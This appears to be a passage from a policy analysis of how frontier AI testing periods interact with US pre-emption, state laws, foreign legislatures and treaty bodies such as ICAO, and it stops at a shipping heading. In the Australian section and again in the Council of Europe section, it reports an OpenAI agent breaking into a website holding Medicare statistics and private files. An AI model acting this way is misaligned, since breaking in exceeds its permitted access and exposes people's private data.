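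A private AI body would therefore be fairly safe legally if it proposed tests and a federal agency approved them, but at much greater risk if it could block a release by itself. A developer might lose its lead over its rivals during a delay of a few months, and a government review after that would come too late, as it would have for Alpine. Hassabis's second stage could meet this objection if Congress let the developer appeal to an agency before the ban took effect, although the model would have to stay off the market while the agency decided.

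This model fits an international body poorly, because ISO would be unlikely to let a US agency rewrite its standards the way the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules. The agency could instead decide whether to accept each edition for use in the United States, as agencies already do when they incorporate standards by reference.

### What the state frontier laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. None requires developers to wait a set number of days before releasing a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares these laws with other US bills and international frameworks up to June 2026. It finds that all three state laws share the same core requirements. Developers must write a safety framework, assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find and publish the framework, with redactions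 if necessary.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts its heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report serious risks.

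New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to CSIS, both laws at some point in drafting required developers to use outside evaluators, but the requirement was removed before the final text. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used any. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits.

California's SB 53 already gives outside standards a small legal role. A large developer's framework must explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. The developer doesn't have to adopt a 30-day testing standard, for example, but if it commits to one in its published framework, that commitment becomes enforceable because SB 53 requires companies to comply with their own frameworks.

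In 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, the California bill that OpenAI's Lehane supported in September. As introduced, it would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries and damage caused by a certified model. A standard used by such an organisation would have affected how state courts decided cases, but only because the state legislature had given it that effect.

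### OpenAI's plan to adopt the state laws and then pre-empt them

OpenAI wants Congress to turn the common core of the three state laws into federal law. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) calls this "reverse federalism", because the states develop the rules first and Congress then adopts them. The federal law would require evaluations of severe risks, published safety frameworks, yearly independent audits, incident reports, protection of model weights and protection for whistleblowers. Congress would then pre-empt state laws that regulate the same frontier risks. States could still legislate on matters such as child protection and the environment.

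The plan also goes beyond the state laws. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by Congress, the developer could release the model without penalty.

For a state with a 60-day testing statute, this deadline would matter more than the common core. If Congress gave CAISI 30 days, OpenAI's pre-emption clause would probably override the state's longer period, and no government in the United States could then make a developer wait more than 30 days. Existing state laws provide no evidence of whether that is long enough, because none of them has a waiting period. It is therefore fair to say that the plan adopts the states' consensus on audits and reporting, but much less fair to say so about testing before release.

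### The federal attempts to override state AI laws

Without waiting for Congress, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States with AI rules judged "onerous" also lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

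An executive order directs federal officials and can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued. The task force has to find an existing federal law or constitutional rule that the state has broken. It might argue that the state burdens interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

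The FTC voted in July 2026 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under that statement, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be pre-empted "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", Broadband Breakfast reports. Federal law does pre-empt state law that conflicts with it, but a policy statement can't create a federal scheme for the state law to conflict with. In *Wyeth v. Levine* in 2009, the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's claim, made in the introduction to a regulation, that its rules displaced state lawsuits over drug labels. Courts would probably give the FTC's statement little weight too.

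The pressure on states may have worked even without a court ruling. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a law that EPIC says dropped important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's legislators had postponed the original Act before the lawsuits, so they may well have weakened it anyway. The federal role is clearer in Utah, where the White House wrote to a senior Republican in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but failed in the state senate.

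### The bills in Congress

Congress has so far refused to pre-empt the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House tried again in March 2026 with a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". (In this debate, a "national standard" means one federal rule for the whole country and has nothing to do with a document from ISO.)

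In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would impose new federal duties on frontier developers and bar state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected that technology companies would use the clause to challenge state protections in court.

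In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, and every frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The largest developers would also have to hire an independent organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods.

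Section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies and people who use AI, their protections for children and control over their own AI purchases. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal duties.

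A court would probably apply the clause to laws that states have already passed. The clause stops states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that it is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. However, judges give more weight to a statute's text than to its sponsors' explanations, and the bill doesn't define "new", so a state might argue that the word protects its existing laws.

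Section 9 would also take effect on enactment, but developers would have at least a year before they had to publish federal safety frameworks or undergo audits. State duties could lapse long before these federal duties began. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise supports the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The clause on incident reporting covers incidents involving any AI model, while the federal reporting duty it protects applies only to frontier models.

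Supporters of a single federal law argue that companies can't easily follow 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, made this case at a conference on 1 December. His example, reported in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), was online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they need to do it. His association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) that most of this is extra tax revenue, which the association assumes would follow from faster AI adoption.

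The argument is much weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. Only three states had passed frontier laws by mid-2026, and those laws are largely consistent. A developer that must report an incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. A single federal form would save some paperwork, but that is a poor reason to stop a state from requiring tests that the federal government doesn't.

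Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But at the same conference he attacked a three-year bar on state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". That bar was in the June draft. The bar in the bill introduced in July has no time limit, so his objection applies even more strongly to it.

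Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill, but she hadn't released the full text by the end of the month. The outline includes what she calls "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Unless the current Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

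A floor would preserve most of what the states have done, but someone would have to decide when a state law is "more protective". A 60-day testing period is clearly more protective than 30 days of the same tests. If a state required a shorter test with fuller access to the model's weights, the comparison would be much harder, and a developer could sue over it.

### Why a federal statute is the reliable route

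A federal statute avoids the weak points of the other routes, because judges don't have to ask whether it is self-executing or resembles an old settlement of claims. Congress can regulate trade between the states, which plainly includes selling access to an AI model across the country, and a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. To make an outside standard binding on developers and a limit on the states, Congress would have to name the standard, say who approves later editions, and state whether the standard is a floor or a ceiling for state rules.

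Congress has already let an outside standard displace state law on toys. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 made ASTM F963, a toy safety standard written by a private body, mandatory. When that body revises the standard, the new version becomes federal law after 180 days, unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission decides within 90 days that the revision doesn't improve safety. States generally can't set different requirements for the same risk, but they could keep toy safety rules already in force if they filed them with the Commission within 90 days.

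This would be a practical model for frontier AI. An outside body could update its tests quickly, a federal agency could reject a bad update, and Congress could decide openly what happens to existing state laws. The agency would need enough technical staff to judge the tests within its deadline. Otherwise, updates would become law without review, and a court might then find that the private body was making the law.

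Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act as introduced would displace state laws whether or not the Commerce Department adopted an outside standard. The bill doesn't name a standard, but it would require developers to explain how they use "widely-accepted" international approaches. The department could later write a standard into its minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

### The test case in a US state

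Suppose that a US state has passed the 60-day testing statute, and the developer has completed 30 days of testing under the international standard.

| Federal law in force | Can the state still enforce its 60 days? | When may the developer release? |
|---|---|---|
| None on frontier models | Yes | After 60 days |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Probably not, if the tests concern catastrophic risks | Once it meets its federal duties, even before day 30 |
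| Trahan's proposed floor | Probably yes | After 60 days |
| OpenAI's plan | Probably not | Once CAISI finishes its evaluation or misses its deadline |
| A statute that makes the 30-day standard the maximum | No | On day 31 |
| A statute that names the 30-day standard but doesn't mention state laws | Uncertain | After 60 days, unless a court finds that Congress meant 30 days as a ceiling |

Without a federal act, the developer's certificate doesn't override the state statute, and neither would a treaty that isn't self-executing or a favourable WTO ruling. The developer could ask a court to block the statute for burdening interstate commerce, but a state that treats local and outside developers alike should have a good defence.

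The developer would probably win under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because the state would be requiring an outside evaluation of catastrophic risks as a condition of release. The international standard would not affect the result. A state that required 60 days of testing for something else, such as discrimination in hiring, could argue that its statute fell outside section 9.

The last row of the table is the most likely to lead to years of litigation. The two periods don't directly conflict, so a court would have to decide, as in the airbag and seatbelt cases, whether Congress chose 30 days to get models to market sooner or only to guarantee a minimum of testing.

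If Congress itself had passed the 60-day statute, the developer would have to wait 60 days even if the president had promised other governments that 30 would be enough.

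## How can other national legislatures adopt, change or refuse a standard?

Outside the United States and the EU, a legislature that wants to keep its own testing period can nearly always do so. It loses that control mainly if it has already approved a treaty that its courts apply directly, or passed a statute that leaves the choice to whoever writes the standard. Australia, Britain, China and South Korea have all kept the power to decide so far, though Britain doesn't yet have a frontier AI law that a standard could override.

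### Treaties that need a statute and treaties that don't

British ministers can ratify a treaty, but it doesn't change domestic law until Parliament passes an Act to implement it. Britain's highest court applied this rule strictly in 1989, after the International Tin Council, a body of governments that propped up the price of tin, ran out of money. Its creditors tried to make the member governments pay. The judges wouldn't enforce any rights that the tin treaty might have created, because Parliament had never made the treaty part of English law. If a British statute required 60 days of testing before an AI model's release, and ministers ratified a treaty allowing release after 30 days, British courts would keep enforcing the 60-day requirement.

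Under the UK's Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, ministers must normally put a treaty before both Houses of Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, ministers can go ahead only after explaining why they still want to and waiting another 21 sitting days. The Commons can block the treaty again during that time, as often as it likes. The unelected House of Lords can only force ministers to give reasons. In January 2024 it voted to delay an asylum treaty with Rwanda, but the government ratified the treaty that April.

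The 2010 Act neither lets Parliament amend a treaty nor guarantees a debate on it. It also doesn't cover decisions made under a treaty unless they amend the treaty itself. If an AI treaty created a body that revised its tests every quarter, Parliament might examine the treaty once and never see the revisions. The implementing Act gives Parliament much more control, because Parliament can refuse to pass it or use it to make ministers bring back each new version of the tests.

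The Netherlands has nearly the opposite rule. Under Articles 93 and 94 of its constitution, courts must set aside a statute that conflicts with a published treaty provision if the provision's content can bind everyone. The same applies to decisions of international institutions. A treaty body's revised test could therefore override a Dutch statute without a vote in the Dutch parliament.

The Dutch Supreme Court used this power in 2014 to strike down the government's exemption of small cafés without staff from the smoking ban. A non-smokers' association had relied on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which requires protection from smoke in indoor public places. The court found that the treaty was precise enough for a judge to apply and left no room for the exemption. A treaty clause allowing a developer to release a model after 30 days of testing would probably be precise enough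 too.

The Dutch parliament therefore has to act early. A treaty can't bind the Netherlands without its approval, but silence can count as approval unless one of the chambers, or a fifth of the members of either, asks for a vote within 30 days. After that, a new statute won't restore the old rule, because the treaty outranks later statutes as well. (As an EU member, the Netherlands probably couldn't have the 60-day statute in the first place.)

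South Korea is somewhere in between. Its constitution gives treaties the same rank as statutes, so courts can apply them directly but a later statute can generally displace them. In 2005 its Supreme Court annulled a provincial ordinance that favoured local produce in school meals, because it broke WTO rules. The province's own education chief had brought the challenge. Four years later the same court held that a private company couldn't rely on WTO agreements to bring such a challenge. A foreign AI developer's challenge would probably fail for that reason, though a Korean province's own AI ordinance would be more vulnerable.

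### The tools a legislature has

Suppose a country adopts the 30-day standard, and the standards body later cuts the period to 20 days. The effect on that country's law depends on how its legislature adopted the standard.

| Instrument | What the country requires after the cut | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Static reference: the law names one edition | 30 days | The tests go out of date |
| Dynamic reference: the law follows the latest edition | 20 days, without a vote | Legislators may not notice |
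| Delegated power with a veto: a minister adopts each edition and parliament can reject it | 20 days only if the minister adopts the change and parliament lets it stand | Parliaments seldom use the veto |
| Expiry date: the adoption lapses unless the legislature renews it | 30 days until the date, then whatever the legislature chooses | If nobody acts, there may be no rule at all |
| Stated right to be stricter | At least the standard's period, and more if the regulator asks for it | Somebody has to use the right |
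| Reservation: the country joins a treaty without accepting its testing period | Whatever its own law requires | Many treaties restrict reservations |
| Refusal | Whatever its own law requires | Trade complaints, or developers that skip the market |

Australia's Legislation Act 2003 makes static references the default, so a regulation can't automatically adopt later changes to an outside document unless the Act that authorises it allows this. Canada has let its regulators use dynamic references more freely since 2015, but they must make sure the document is accessible. A person can't be punished for breaking a rule in a document that wasn't accessible.

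The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that a British frontier AI law should leave most technical details, including thresholds, requirements and evaluation metrics, to a competent authority. The case for delegation is strong for metrics, which experts will need to correct often, but much weaker for the length of a testing period, which is partly a political choice about how much delay a country will accept for more safety.

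A veto can keep that choice with elected members, if they have the time and expertise to use it. In Australia, either house can disallow a regulation if a member gives notice within 15 sitting days after it is tabled. If the house does not deal with the motion within another 15 sitting days, the regulation is automatically disallowed. This is a much better design than one in which delay favours the government. The British House of Commons can also annul many regulations, but after annulling one in October 1979, it did not annul another in the following four decades.

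An expiry date makes the legislature review the standard even if nobody complains. Australian regulations generally lapse after ten years, which is far too long for a test of frontier models, so a two-year limit would be more useful. The statute should also provide a fallback, such as its own 60-day period, in case the adoption lapses during an election.

A legislature can't rely on a reservation as a later remedy. Under the general law of treaties, a country must make one when it signs or joins, and can't make one that the treaty forbids or that defeats the treaty's purpose. (Aviation has a looser system in which countries file differences from a standard, and some countries carve parts out of the international accounting standards when they adopt them.)

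### One sentence that makes a floor or a ceiling

A legislature could adopt the 30-day standard with this clause:

> Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must complete the testing in Standard X. The regulator may require further testing.

The second sentence makes the 30 days a floor. If the drafters changed "may" to "may not", it would become a ceiling for the regulator, with no change to the standard itself. The same is true of a treaty that says "a party" instead of "the regulator", except that the ceiling then binds the whole country.

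A clause about evidence can also create a ceiling, though less obviously. Suppose a statute requires 60 days of testing but also says, "A certificate under Standard X is sufficient evidence of compliance with this Act." A developer with a certificate for 30 days of testing could argue that it has complied with the whole Act, and it would have a good chance of winning. Legislators who only want to save developers from repeating tests should say that the certificate counts towards the 60 days.

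### Australia's compulsory AI Standards

Australia's government has yet to choose among these tools. In December 2025 it put a plan for ten mandatory guardrails on hold (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed course and promised to legislate national AI standards, with a bill expected in early 2027 (Information Age, *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*).

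An incident then strengthened the case for binding rules. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that held Medicare statistics and private files. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it wrote to a generic inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

On 10 November ministers announced six duties for frontier AI companies, which Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets out. The companies would have to:

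- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- report incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

In Australia, a new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties". The Australian AI Safety Institute would assess the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government hasn't said which models would be covered or how long an evaluation would take.

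The planned "Australian AI Standards" would be legislation, so unlike an ISO standard, they would bind companies from the start. It is much less clear how they would follow international standards. In a joint statement quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, ministers said the regulator would work with the institute on "technical expertise and oversight as global standards evolve". This suggests Australia will watch global standards, but not that it will automatically adopt them.

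The duty to respond to updated standards could have more effect, depending on the drafting. Australia would keep control over updates if its regulator had to approve each one, but would hand that control to the standards body if the bill required companies to follow the latest edition of an outside text. Parliament would have to expressly authorise regulations to impose this requirement, because of the default in the 2003 Act.

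An Australian parliamentary committee has since recommended aligning with international standards "where appropriate". It also suggested that companies training models abroad could meet the evaluation requirements through the network of national AI safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The AI Security Institute (2026), the network's British member, reports that the network completed its first best-practice guidance this year. The committee's suggestion would save a small institute a lot of work. But an evaluation done to another country's requirements could then satisfy Australian law, so Australia's parliament would need to decide what such an evaluation must include.

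Australia's government may avoid fixed requirements altogether. In October an assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, said it was considering a law under which companies would be judged on how well they manage risk, without a list of particular threats. He argued that voluntary codes are too weak when companies face competitive pressure and that detailed rules go out of date, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026).

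If the law took this form, the regulator would have to decide what counts as good risk management. It might well base that decision on an international standard, and the 30 days could then become normal practice without parliament having voted for them.

### Britain's voluntary best practice

Britain has taken a softer approach. The AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to work out best practice with the companies, and this best practice could later inform formal technical standards.

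The institute can't impose requirements. It has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute's access still depends on voluntary agreements. A statute could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer whose own government forbade it to share the model would then have to stay out of the British market.

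British ministers promised "highly targeted legislation" on the most powerful AI systems in the government's response to a consultation on AI and cybersecurity. No such law existed when the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* in November 2026. The report identifies ten gaps, including the lack of powers to obtain models, require safety evidence before release and stop a deployment. It argues that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. The government has so far offered narrower amendments to a cybersecurity bill, which would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

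The voluntary approach's one real advantage is influence over what other countries adopt. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* proposed a voluntary national code that would become the basis of a global technical standard. In 2025, ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, published a specification based on the code. Britain could try the same with frontier testing, but if its testing code became an international standard first, it could weaken a later British law.

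### China and South Korea

China decides separately whether to adopt an international standard and whether to make it compulsory. Its Standardization Law divides national standards into compulsory ones, marked GB, and recommended ones, marked GB/T. The government can make a standard compulsory on grounds such as health, safety and national security. The legislature passed the law but doesn't vote on individual standards.

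China has generally adopted international AI standards as recommended standards, not compulsory ones. In 2024 it adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, as GB/T 45081 without technical changes. Its standards writers can also publish a modified version of an ISO text, in which they mark and explain the technical differences. But China wrote its own compulsory standard on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025.

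A company that needs to register a public chatbot with China's internet regulator has a strong reason to follow GB/T 45654, even though the standard is only recommended. It covers the security of generative AI services, including what a provider should test before launch. If ISO published the 30-day standard, China could adopt it unchanged as a recommended standard and still require 60 days in a compulsory one.

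Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, the government may publish AI standards and recommend that companies follow them. Certification is voluntary, although providers of "high-impact" AI, used in fields such as health care, are supposed to try to obtain it.

The Act's safety duties apply to the most heavily trained systems. A presidential decree sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks, set up a process for handling safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. The Act sets no waiting period before release. The ministry issues a notice on how companies should carry out the duties, and an ISO testing method could enter Korean law through such a notice without a vote in the National Assembly. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it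 would not impose any for at least the first year.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI. *Part 4* (2026), a guide by the law firm RPC, calls it the main legally binding international treaty on the subject. The treaty shows how much freedom governments tend to keep when they negotiate binding rules.

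The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature requires each party to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must have measures for identifying and reducing risks, including testing before first use "where appropriate". Each party must also set up independent oversight, report on its progress within two years of joining, and consider whether some uses need a ban or moratorium.

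The Council of Europe's AI treaty doesn't set a testing period or a threshold for frontier models, or name a technical standard. Parties must apply its principles to public authorities, but can choose between applying them to private companies and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the principles and Ukraine the other measures, while the EU will rely on its AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and parties needn't apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems that aren't yet available, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights, as an agent that broke into a health website during training arguably did.

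Article 22 provides that nothing in the convention limits a party's ability to "grant a wider measure of protection". The convention therefore sets a low minimum. The parties' conference can make recommendations but can't impose a stricter or looser rule, since an amendment needs every party's acceptance. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose. The only reservation the convention allows is for federal countries, whose central governments may be unable to bind their states or provinces. A party can leave with about three months' notice.

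Even these modest terms have attracted few ratifications. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 20 countries and the EU as signatories to the convention, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, in May. The convention can't enter into force until at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. It can't be in force in December 2026, even if several countries ratified it immediately after 23 October.

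National procedure explains some of the delay. When North Macedonia signed in May, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, praised the flexibility the convention leaves to states. The country still planned to review its laws before ratifying, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција* (2026). A treaty with fixed testing periods would give each country more to review and object to.

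### Keeping the 60 days

In a country with Britain's system, the developer in the test case can't release its model on day 31, whatever treaty ministers have ratified, because the 60-day requirement remains law until the legislature changes it. The Council of Europe's convention wouldn't help the developer in any country, since it leaves parties free to require more testing.

In a country with the Dutch system and no EU law to consider, the treaty's wording determines whether a statute's 60-day wait before release still applies. If the treaty requires "at least 30 days", the developer must still wait 60. If it entitles developers to release after 30 days, a court would probably set the statute aside and the developer could release on day 31. To prevent that, parliament would have to refuse the treaty or insist on a permitted reservation before ratification. After ratification, the country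 would have to renegotiate the treaty or withdraw from it. In South Korea, the legislature could probably restore the 60-day wait by passing it again after the treaty took effect, although the country would then be in breach of the treaty.

Most legislatures are more likely to lose the 60 days through a careless reference in their own statute. A country that wants to use the standard without accepting its testing period could write:

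> A developer must complete 60 days of independent testing before it releases a frontier model. It may use the methods in Standard X (2027 edition). A certificate under that standard counts only towards the days of testing it covers.

Under this clause, the developer gets credit for the 30 days it has done and has to test for another 30.

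## How do treaty bodies in aviation, shipping and road vehicles bind states?

Governments have given a few international bodies more power than ISO has, and more than most of the 2026 proposals would give an AI body. In aviation, shipping and road vehicles, a treaty body can keep making new rules after governments have joined, and a rule can bind a country that never voted for it. However, each treaty lets a country opt out of particular rules.

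In aviation and shipping, a country can usually keep a stricter national rule, though in aviation it may not be able to apply that rule to foreign aircraft. Under the vehicle agreement, a country that has chosen to apply an international regulation generally can't keep a stricter rule on the same subject.

### Aviation standards and the right to differ

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, manages over 12,000 standards and recommended practices on subjects from pilots' licences to accident investigation. ICAO says a new one typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption.

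The 1944 *Chicago Convention*, which founded ICAO, lets the organisation's Council adopt standards by a two-thirds vote, or 24 of its 36 member states. A standard normally takes effect within three months unless a majority of all ICAO member states, at least 97, register their disapproval.

Article 38 of the Convention lets a government depart from a standard if it finds the standard impracticable or "deems it necessary" to have different rules. It must notify ICAO of the difference, within 60 days in the case of an amendment, and ICAO then tells the other members. The government doesn't need anyone's permission, and it doesn't have to show that the standard would be ineffective, as it might have to under WTO law.

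ICAO's *Note on the Notification of Differences* sorts the differences that states file into three categories: national rules that are stricter than the standard, rules that achieve the same aim by other means, and rules that are less protective. A stricter rule is therefore an ordinary kind of difference. Rich countries also admit to falling short of the standards. In a filing published by Airservices Australia (2025), Australia states that its meteorological authority doesn't regulate or oversee the country's aviation weather service.

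Many governments don't file their differences at all, or file them badly. An extract from ICAO's manual on the subject, on the bookselling site GlobalSpec, reports that over 70% of states had no effective system for identifying and notifying differences. An AI treaty with a similar clause would need to address this, or developers would struggle to find out which countries' tests differed from the standard.

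### When a stricter rule meets a foreign aircraft

Countries may differ from ICAO's standards, but Article 33 limits what they can demand of foreign aircraft. A country must recognise another member's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences if the requirements behind them are at least equal to ICAO's minimum standards. Those minimum standards can therefore be the most it may demand.

A US court enforced this ceiling after an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago in May 1979, killing 273 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded US-registered DC-10s and closed US airspace to foreign ones. European authorities soon cleared their own DC-10s, but the FAA kept them out for several more weeks. British Caledonian and other foreign airlines sued. In 1981 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that the FAA had acted unlawfully because it hadn't found that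 the foreign certificates fell below ICAO's minimum.

This is about as close as aviation comes to an international standard overriding a national safety measure. Even here, the standard depended on national law, since a US statute required the FAA to respect the country's treaty obligations. Governments also don't always feel bound by Article 33 in a crisis. In 2019, for example, most of them closed their airspace to the Boeing 737 MAX.

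### How ICAO audits governments

ICAO audits the national authorities that are supposed to inspect airlines, rather than inspecting every airline itself. In its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme, auditors work through at least 851 questions in eight areas, including legislation, licensing and accident investigation, and mark each answer satisfactory or not. La Nación's *Costa Rica cae en nota de seguridad aérea de OACI* explains that a country's score is its share of satisfactory answers.

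Even after more than 25 years of audits, countries passed an average of 69% of the audit questions in 2025, according to ICAO. They did worst at fixing known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out regular inspections. ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022-2024* gives a similar average for the audits of those three years, but only 56% for accident investigation.

Individual states' scores can change a lot. Nigeria's rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. Costa Rica's fell from 89.7% in 2017 to 61.9% in late 2025, but the old score remained official for those eight years. ICAO carried out only 20 audit activities in 2025, and a senior official, Serkan Simitcioglu, says in ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) that ICAO needs to explore time limits for old results.

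An AI body could use similar audits to check whether a national regulator has the legal powers and staff to test frontier models. One proposal to certify whole jurisdictions for AI borrows from ICAO's system. The AI body would have to repeat its audits far more often than ICAO does, since an eight-year-old score would predate every current frontier model and probably the regulator too.

### The countries that punish a bad audit

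ICAO has few penalties of its own. The Convention lets ICAO's Assembly suspend the vote of a state that loses a dispute with another state and does not comply with the decision. Members must also close their airspace to any airline that the Council finds is defying a final decision. Neither power matters much in routine safety oversight, where the main pressure comes from countries that control access to large markets.

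The United States rates other countries' aviation authorities. US regulations require foreign airlines flying there to meet ICAO's safety standards for international commercial flights, and the FAA assesses an airline's home authority before the airline gets a permit. Category 1 means the authority supervises its airlines to ICAO's standards, and Category 2 means it doesn't. The FAA therefore uses its powers under US law to enforce minimum standards set by ICAO.

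India's downgrade shows how an ICAO audit can lead to a US penalty. In December 2012 ICAO raised two "significant safety concerns" about India, and by August 2013 it had accepted that India had resolved them. The FAA still audited India itself and moved it to Category 2 in January 2014, as PTI's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026) recounts. The main problem was a shortage of flight inspectors, according to Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight*. Indian airlines could keep their existing US flights under closer surveillance, but couldn't expand or change them. India regained Category 1 in April 2015. The FAA finished another audit of India on 20 November 2026 and will take at least a few months to announce the result.

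Mexico was without Category 1 status, the FAA's highest aviation safety rating, from May 2021 to September 2023. During that time its airlines couldn't add US routes, and US airlines couldn't sell seats on Mexican-operated flights under their own flight codes, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). In August 2026 the FAA assessed Mexico again on 339 items and raised 21 observations. Mexico keeps its rating for now, and the final result is due in February 2027, according to Por Esto's *México mantiene Categoría 1 en seguridad aérea, pero FAA detecta 21 observaciones* (2026). To avoid another downgrade, Mexico is giving its aviation authority more money and 100 new staff, according to *FAA-Herabstufung* on the German trade site airliners.de.

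Mexico's new hiring is good evidence that the rating changes what governments do, though not always quickly. Thailand spent ten years in Category 2, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). A country whose airlines don't want to fly to the United States has even less reason to care about its rating. In 2013 the FAA began removing countries from its list if their airlines had neither flown to the United States nor shared flight codes with US airlines for four years, and the countries had no significant dealings with the agency.

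The European Union goes further and bans unsafe airlines. Its air safety list of June 2025 barred 169 airlines, 142 of them because the EU didn't trust the authorities of the 17 countries that had certified them. A well-run airline can therefore be banned because its home regulator is weak.

### Shipping rules that pass by silence

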